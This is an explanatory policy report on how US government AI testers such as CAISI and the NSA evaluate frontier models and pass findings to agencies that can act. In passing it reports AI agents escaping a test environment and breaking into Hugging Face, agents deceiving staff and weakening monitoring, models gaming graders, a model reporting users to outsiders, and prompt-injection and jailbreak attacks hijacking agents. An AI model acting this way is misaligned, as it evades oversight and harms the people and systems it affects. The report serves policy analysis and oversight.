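# Getting AI assessments to the US agencies that can act on them

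## Who tests AI for the US government, and who can act on the results

The US government tests advanced AI models in one set of offices and keeps most of the power to act on the results in another. Since late 2023 the main testing office has been a small centre in the Commerce Department, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff test whether a model can, for instance, help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Officials elsewhere decide whether to restrict exports, order security fixes or change federal rules.

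In September 2025 the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a comparison of leading US models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its evaluators found DeepSeek's models susceptible to certain adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave), according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CAISI could warn people about the models, but it had no authority to remove them from government networks or stop businesses from using them.

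### Testers and policy agencies

A technical assessment body is a government office that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, usually without power to impose anything. The clearest example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. A policy agency is a government office with legal power to act on a finding. Examples include the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks and can order other agencies to fix security flaws in them. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* mentions that the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the AI company Anthropic in June 2026. CAISI does not have the power to impose such restrictions.

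A government needs both situational awareness and policy agility. Situational awareness is its ability to detect, analyse and understand new AI capabilities and what they mean for national security and society. Policy agility is its ability to quickly change rules, or use the powers it already has, once it knows of a risk. Testers mostly supply situational awareness, while policy agility depends mostly on the policy agencies, and on the White House and Congress above them.

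A single agency can both test products and act on the results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, analyses the data and sets national safety standards. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) contrasts this with how the government handles AI. The AI testers lack such powers partly because the government put their centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and voluntary standards, while BIS already handled export licensing.

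The testers also need companies to cooperate. Egan and colleagues mention an AI developer that reportedly received legal advice against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, because doing so might expose it to liability and regulation. Lawyers would have more reason to give that advice if the office asking to see the model could also penalise its maker. This is a reason to deny the testers that power, but without it they have to pass a finding to another office before the government can act on it.

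CAISI and BIS could work closely together, since both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. When the secretary reorganised CAISI in 2025, the announcement named BIS among the bureaus the centre would regularly work with.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary memorandums that gave it access to models before their public release.

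In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The criticism is surprising because the institute's arrangements with companies had always been voluntary. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the new mandate focused on national security and competition with other countries.

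The statement lists six functions for CAISI. It was to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. It was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was to assess American and rival systems and the state of international competition, and to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. It was also to coordinate evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and to represent US interests abroad against what the department calls burdensome regulation of American technology.

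The present name follows from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" on their websites and in their reports and correspondence. It defines those terms as covering the same technologies as "artificial intelligence", so the new terms did not widen anyone's remit.

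NIST does not say when the centre itself was renamed, but it was almost certainly in the two weeks after the order. The new name had appeared by 12 October in a Reuters item carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six functions of 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

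Neither version of the centre can demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. The agreements and standards are voluntary. In October 2026, CAISI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued ten practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten as voluntary.

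By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not yet released. Experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI operates on about $10 million a year and, as of November 2026, had no permanent director.

Testing is only part of the centre's job. A March 2026 briefing (NIST, 2026) lists five focus areas: supporting the adoption of AI in the US economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre therefore has to examine the products of an industry it is also supposed to promote.

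The centre can only report its findings, and sometimes people take notice. In June 2026, a letter posted by Senator Budd's office (*CAISI Letter*, 2026) cited the centre's published research on security vulnerabilities. But senators' offices, companies and other agencies are free to ignore its findings.

### The other testers

CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, but some of the most worrying questions about a model involve classified information, such as how a real cyber operation works or which details of a weapon design matter. Other parts of the government hold that knowledge.

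Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, tests new models against a secret benchmark and decides which count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, suggested in July 2025 that the government could build testing harnesses, the software that runs a model through its tests, at the Energy Department. The department's national laboratories hold much of the government's nuclear expertise.

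An NSA result determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model" under the order, because that status applies to models above a classified threshold of cyber capability. A CAISI result, by contrast, has no official consequence until someone else acts on it. The framework for covered frontier models is voluntary for developers, though, so an NSA result does not by itself compel a company to do anything.

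### Awareness, agility and incident response

CNAS offers the most developed account of how testing and acting should fit together. Egan and colleagues argue that the government needs situational awareness and policy agility, in roughly the senses given above, as well as incident response, the ability to contain and recover from a major AI-related incident. Such a response may involve federal agencies, states, companies and foreign partners at once.

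One definition of situational awareness requires that information flow from AI developers to the government and that people inside the government be able to interpret it. A test score alone does not meet this definition. For example, evaluators might discover that a model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls water treatment plants. To interpret that finding, the government would also need someone who knows how many plants run the software, how quickly their operators can repair it, and who is likely to attack them.

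Officials then need policy agility to act in time. They could order repairs, restrict access to the model or warn the utilities, but they need to know which of these steps the law allows and who has to approve it. If an attack comes first, they move to incident response, which goes better if they have already settled the legal and practical arrangements.

Each capacity strengthens the others. Awareness helps officials decide which rules to reconsider and which incidents to rehearse. Agility lets them put protections in place after a warning but before the harm occurs, and update how they gather information when existing arrangements fall behind. An incident provides lessons for both awareness and agility. Investigators at the water plants, for example, would learn what the testers had failed to test for and which rule was missing.

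Testing AI can be useful even when the government can't act quickly on the results. Egan and colleagues write that without the capacity to act quickly, "even perfect situational awareness is meaningless," but taken literally this is false, and their own report contains counterexamples. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September 2025 that work with CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find vulnerabilities in their defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. A company can fix such vulnerabilities without any action by a policy agency. Advance warning can also help the government strengthen its biological defences, which takes time but not necessarily a new rule.

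The paper's next claim, that awareness is necessary but not sufficient for good rules, is more careful and hard to dispute. It matters most when no cooperative company is ready to fix the problem, as with the DeepSeek evaluation. A developer that has asked for CAISI's help may well patch what CAISI finds, but a foreign developer with no agreement has much less reason to. Any protection for American users then has to come from the users themselves or from an agency with power over them.

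Acting quickly without enough knowledge can also do harm. Egan and colleagues cite a letter from early 2023 in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. They argue that if policymakers had acted on it, the United States would have given up large benefits because of speculative fears. That may not settle the matter, since nobody knows what a pause would have achieved. But the example explains why they want policymakers to be agile and to act on evidence. They add that this agility must not weaken democratic accountability.

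### The AI Action Plan

Much of the argument about connecting testers with policy agencies refers to *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the plan draws on more than 10,000 public comments, and OSTP led the drafting and oversees the implementation. The plan responds to a January 2025 executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

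The plan consists of policy recommendations to federal agencies. It is not a statute or regulation, and it gives no agency new legal powers. Egan and colleagues call it a "high-level blueprint" and say that many of its initiatives still need additional authorities, detailed rules and money.

The plan has still had effects, because it states what the President wants from the people who work for him. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with AI companies partly to reflect the plan. NIST presented the October 2026 practices on AI incidents as progress on one of the plan's recommendations.

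The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) has only one sentence on the plan, about removing onerous regulations. Egan and colleagues focus instead on its national security provisions. They note that it directs CAISI to work with other agencies on evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, and they credit it with outlining pathways "between technical assessment bodies and policy agencies", along with new links between the intelligence agencies and BIS. They see these as building blocks for agility because they help a warning reach the office best placed to act on it.

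They object that the plan covers only how information moves and has no mechanism for changing policy rapidly when a model crosses a critical threshold. They also point out that officials took 180 days after the January order just to write the plan's recommendations, and that the length of the software engineering tasks AI models could complete nearly tripled over that period.

Executive Order 14409, issued a little over six months after the CNAS report, created a threshold for cyber capability, but a threshold alone does not provide a way to change policy when a model crosses it. Heise online describes a modest consequence for a model above the threshold: the NSA informs AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

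## What AI companies let the government see

Government testers need access to a model before its release if they are to warn someone who can act before the public starts using it. If they get the model a month early, they have at most a month to find a problem and give that warning. Most of their access comes from agreements that companies enter voluntarily. The government has also used legal powers to demand information, and it sometimes hears from companies' own employees.

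### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the AI Safety Institute in 2024. What the government saw over the next year or so depended heavily on the company. Egan and colleagues found in November 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave CAISI and its British counterpart early access to their flagship models. Elon Musk's xAI had also signed a memorandum, and Google listed government engagement among its AI principles. But the model cards (documents that describe a model and its testing) for Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 did not mention sharing information with the government.

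In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government later took down the announcement. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memorandums (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). These five companies do not include Meta, which also develops advanced models.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let evaluators test models before and after public release. They also support testing in classified environments. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes work by CAISI and the national laboratories that uses classified datasets to measure chemical and biological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, separately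 evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for malware. If evaluators test only the public version and it refuses, they don't learn whether it could have written the malware. A version without safeguards lets them measure that ability. They can then test the public version to see how hard it is to get past the refusals. Officials need both results, because a thief who steals the model or a user who finds a good jailbreak may get something close to the unprotected version.

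The total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 shows that companies were using the agreements, but it is a poor measure of how good the access was, because it counts a long test of an unreleased model the same as a quick test of a public one.

Some companies may hesitate to open their systems because they fear leaks. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If that works, a company could let the government test more while handing over fewer secrets.

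CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without an agreement because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and run. But CAISI got the weights at the same time as everyone else, so it could not warn anyone before the models were released.

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 created a second voluntary arrangement, centred on cyber capability. Section 3(b) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to design a framework with developers. Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can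 work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the order's wording. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so officials might have more than 30 days before general release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that a previous draft had a 90-day window, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

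The section covers only models above the order's classified threshold for cyber capability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered, and the government would still depend on CAISI's agreements for that model.

Access also comes with terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Companies have good reasons to want these terms, but the terms could limit which other agencies may learn what the testers found, depending on how officials write them.

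Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Other restrictions on models remain possible, because section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Later the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

The administration finalised the framework in August 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell how much access companies have agreed to give.

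Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, doubts that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that in the eight weeks after the order, the process had no published criteria or fixed timelines, and no legal basis beyond government pressure. On this account, companies probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them. Pressure may well get testers into more models than a request would, but that access depends on which officials are in office and which companies they dislike. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

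In September 2026 the White House announced an accord that involves the government even less. Six companies, including Meta, signed it and promised internal controls, an internal oversight team and an outside auditor or evaluator. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the evaluators report to a committee of the company's own board, and the government does not appoint an auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this "self-policing" with the June order's plan for government scrutiny before release. The accord could produce useful evidence about dangerous models that never reaches the government.

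### When reporting was compulsory

For a little over a year, the government claimed the power to demand information from AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that used section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Section 705 lets the president order assessments of an industry and subpoena information from companies when national defence requires it. The government carried out 17 such assessments between 2018 and 2024.

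The order required companies to report on training and developing powerful models, on who owned and held the model weights, and on the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The rule initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). Because companies had to report on training, officials could learn about a model before there was anything to test, which gave them more warning than a testing agreement that starts with a finished model.

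Critics objected that Biden had stretched a law about military and defence needs to regulate private companies in peacetime, with no urgent need to justify it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Defense Production Act's authorisation lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Egan and colleagues note that Congress had not renewed it by 1 November. Anyone planning to use section 705 again would first have to check that it was in force.

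Other agencies can still compel companies to hand over documents. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it sought records on recent AI security incidents and on the companies' safeguards. Such records may explain what went wrong in an incident, but they are much less useful for finding out what an unreleased model can do.

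### Why companies might share less

Companies that look for dangers and report them can look worse than companies that keep quiet. Anthropic drew criticism after it disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when given prompts that encouraged it to take initiative, often tried to report serious wrongdoing by users to outsiders such as the police or journalists. Later tests found that several other leading models sometimes did the same thing.

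The lawyers who reportedly advised one developer against joint weapons-risk assessments worried that once a company has helped show that its model could help someone build a weapon, it is harder to claim later that it didn't know. A company that never runs the test avoids this problem, although its model is just as dangerous. CSET adds that companies may keep quiet about advanced capabilities to protect a competitive advantage, and about harmful incidents to protect their reputations.

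Companies have still disclosed some problems despite these incentives. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly reported several incidents in which their AI agents had misused outside systems, including government websites. Some of those cases might have come out anyway, because the owners of the systems could have noticed. But on 20 October OpenAI also reported behavior that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering, in which agents working on its internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring.

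In an earlier, less reassuring case, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI did not acknowledge its role until 21 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Protecting whistleblowers

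Employees often see a problem before any government tester can. Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the AI dangers that worry employees aren't illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024.

One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that OpenAI backed down because of media coverage, and that the law offered little help. Anonymous OpenAI employees also told the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 that their contracts required them to notify the company if they communicated with regulators. A requirement like that could keep employees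 from contacting a government office at all.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation when they report security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law. It would also protect them when they report that a company failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law.

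The bill has not passed. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

State law is an imperfect substitute. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's AI safety law narrowed the group of people it protects.

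Even with a good statute, employees would face a hard decision about whether to speak up, because retaliation is difficult to prove. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her colleagues cannot easily tell who is right, and some may decide to keep quiet.

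A whistleblower also needs to reach someone who understands the warning. CSET proposes a secure line to a body such as CAISI or BIS. CAISI seems better suited to hear a technical claim first, since its staff could try to reproduce the problem if the company lets them test the model. BIS would be a better place to report that a company had secretly exported something.

### Should reporting be mandatory?

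Egan and colleagues would keep the voluntary system for now but have OSTP, working with CAISI and other agencies, draw up a plan for mandatory reporting and mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities. The plan would identify which existing powers the government could use and which new ones it would need. Officials would put it into effect if the voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

There is a good case for keeping disclosure voluntary. Officials can change an agreement much faster than Congress can change a law. Companies also give CAISI things that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as unreleased models without their safeguards and help from the engineers who built them. Companies might hold these back if every exchange could lead to a penalty. A reporting rule based on computing power could miss a dangerous model that took less computing to train. And if a law gave the government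 broad power to demand information, an administration could use it to harass companies it disliked.

Officials who wait for the voluntary system to fail may not notice when it does. CAISI knows which models it has tested, but it has no reliable way of knowing which internal results a company left out. Whistleblower protection would give the government a better chance of finding out whether voluntary reporting was working, which makes it useful even to people who oppose mandatory reporting.

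Some proposals are meant to make sharing more attractive. Kolt and colleagues suggest a principle of reciprocity, under which developers would receive safety information from others only if they reported their own. Commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models would go only to the government. Egan and colleagues raise the possibility of protecting companies that share from liability. That would directly address the legal advice, but if the protections were too broad, people harmed by a model could lose evidence they needed in court.

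A duty to report serious incidents seems easier to justify than a duty to submit every model for testing. It would apply after something had gone wrong, and it would leave the testing agreements in place. The government would still need those agreements to find dangerous capabilities that had not yet caused an incident.

Congress has considered both kinds of duty. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers of the most capable models report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators discussed going further and letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products (Reuters, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Trump responded that existing powers were enough. By the end of September, the talks had reportedly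 stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting the act in November to expand incident reporting. Obernolte, its Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

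## Turning a test result into a finding an official can use

GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In each task, the testers give the model a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch that repairs the flaw. The model must build the most powerful attack it can. The test includes 41 flaws and 16 kinds of success, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of the available successes that the model achieves.

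An official who has to decide whether to warn hospitals or restrict an export can't do much with a score of 21.4% alone. To make the finding usable, testers also have to explain things like whether the score is high, whether an ordinary criminal could get the same result, and whether they would get it again if the test were repeated.

### What the official needs to know

The official needs to know what the model can do outside the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, explains this well. The testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that the model could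 attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They added that their network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of what the model could do against well-defended companies.

A capability finding also needs a baseline. For judging whether GLM-5.2 gave criminals something new, the best baseline is an American model with its safeguards on, because that is what criminals could already use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, and both were already public when CAISI tested GLM-5.2. But CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them switched on. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards.

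An official also needs to know who could use the capability, because professional evaluators may get results from a model that a beginner couldn't. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, and they can measure it by randomly giving some participants the model and comparing them with the rest. This is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, and the methods are still unsettled. CAISI asked for public comment on a draft about them on 24 November 2026, in NIST's notice *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Access also matters, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can strip out its refusals. CAISI therefore treats its tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

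Officials also need to know how far to trust the result. CAISI gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but the joint report on Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 a different score, 24%, on the same benchmark. Neither report explains the difference. A standard error covers chance variation but not changes in how testers set up the model, which can matter a lot. For example, GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

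Scores can be too high as well. When CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests, it found models that had obtained the solutions or exploited how the grader worked. A model may also do better on a benchmark's questions than on similar ones. ExecutiveGov describes NIST guidance that treats these two kinds of performance as separate quantities, which evaluators have to calculate differently. Most officials don't need the statistics, but they do need to be told plainly how confident the evaluators are. CAISI's statement that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release is about what they need.

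If other developers will soon match a model, restricting it only delays the spread of its capabilities. AISI, the British institute, found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, and later measured a narrower gap. It cautioned that this gap did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Such estimates are uncertain, but an official still needs one to judge what can be done before other developers catch up. Four months, for example, may be enough to repair a known flaw in hospital software but far too little to replace the software.

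Finally, the testers should say which decision the result bears on, though they don't have to recommend an answer. If a model is good at finding flaws, someone may need to speed up repairs. A model that is easy to trick may need to be kept away from government email. NIST lists how practitioners should interpret and act on evaluation results as an open research question, so testers have little settled guidance.

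### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, answered some of these questions much better than others. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately by CAISI with academics and other agencies.

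The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. That figure doesn't show how much the gap varied between tests. In a table that CAISI published in December, V3.1 scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, against 73.5% for GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89% and the best American model scored 90.2%.

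In the security tests, evaluators ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

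CAISI also reported on cost, politics and popularity. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

The report came out about eight months after DeepSeek released R1 (January 2025), four months after R1-0528 (late May) and six weeks after V3.1 (August). Its main security figures were for R1-0528, which V3.1 had already succeeded. In this case the delay didn't make the warning obsolete, because R1-0528 was more secure than both R1 and the newer V3.1. But people had been downloading the models during that time.

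The evaluation of DeepSeek's models gave an agency most of what it needed to decide whether its staff could build agents on them. It showed what could go wrong, how much more likely that was than with an American alternative, and that the alternative might be cheaper. It was less useful to an agency that wanted to know how many systems were already at risk, because a rise in downloads doesn't show where the models are running or whether they have access to anything sensitive.

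The 94% figure is also easy to misread because it counts responses to malicious requests, and a response can be useless. CAISI later began measuring how much relevant detail the answers contained, and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. An official worried about malware would want to know whether DeepSeek's answers worked, and how much they added to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

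On export controls, the benchmarks could show BIS that DeepSeek was behind, but not whether a shortage of advanced chips caused the lag.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick blurred the findings further by saying that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, which is a danger to the people who rely on them. They were also bad at hacking, but that makes them less dangerous in an attacker's hands. The two findings call for different decisions, probably by different agencies.

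### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI went on to evaluate at least four more Chinese models, the last of them with its British counterpart.

| Model | Released | Report | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
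| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | Dated 8 July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall, and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, but well below the best American models |

The report on GLM-5.2 cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it probably came out at least a month after the model. The Kimi K3 report took a week. It covered only cyber capability, and the testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They estimated the model's overall cyber level from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error. But Moonshot had said it would release the weights by 27 July, so officials could read the result before anyone could download the model. For an official who has to issue a warning, getting the result that early justifies a considerably less precise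 estimate.

The later reports also turned scores into something more intuitive, a lag in months. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from the design of school exams called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

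pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

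A single ability score averages over differences that may matter to an agency. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but on a set of difficult hacking challenges its estimated score was 32%, compared with GPT-5.5's 71%. The GLM-5.2 report gave a separate estimate for cyber, which put the model about four months behind, compared with six months overall, and CISA would want the cyber figure.

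The lag also depends on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old. There is good reason to prefer CAISI's estimate, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and two of them were not public, which would have made them harder for developers to train for. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes CAISI's claim that the gap is widening, citing an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis on which the gap stayed roughly constant. It also suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda.

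The suspicion is reasonable because the centre's job includes promoting American AI. But CAISI has published at least one result unflattering to American companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The trend is harder to settle, and an official would be wise not to base a decision on it. Outsiders can't check newer results in the same way because the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

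### A classified threshold

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 reduces much of this detail to a yes-or-no decision on whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capability and to set the threshold for that category. They had to consult NIST, among others. The NSA's director makes the decision on each model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

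Officials can act quickly on a yes-or-no designation, even if they have no technical training. They can argue about how much hacking ability is too much before a particular company's product is at stake, and they don't have to repeat the argument for every model. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them and for adversaries to learn what the government is worried about.

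But the designation leaves out almost everything discussed above. CISA can't tell from the word "covered" whether a model is good at attacking browsers or power stations, or whether a beginner could use it. A model just below the threshold gets the same result as a harmless one. With a hypothetical threshold of 23% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have fallen short with its score of 21.4% and qualified with its 24%, though the model was the same. The NSA could avoid some of these problems by sending agencies a fuller assessment along with the designation. The order doesn't specify what other agencies should receive.

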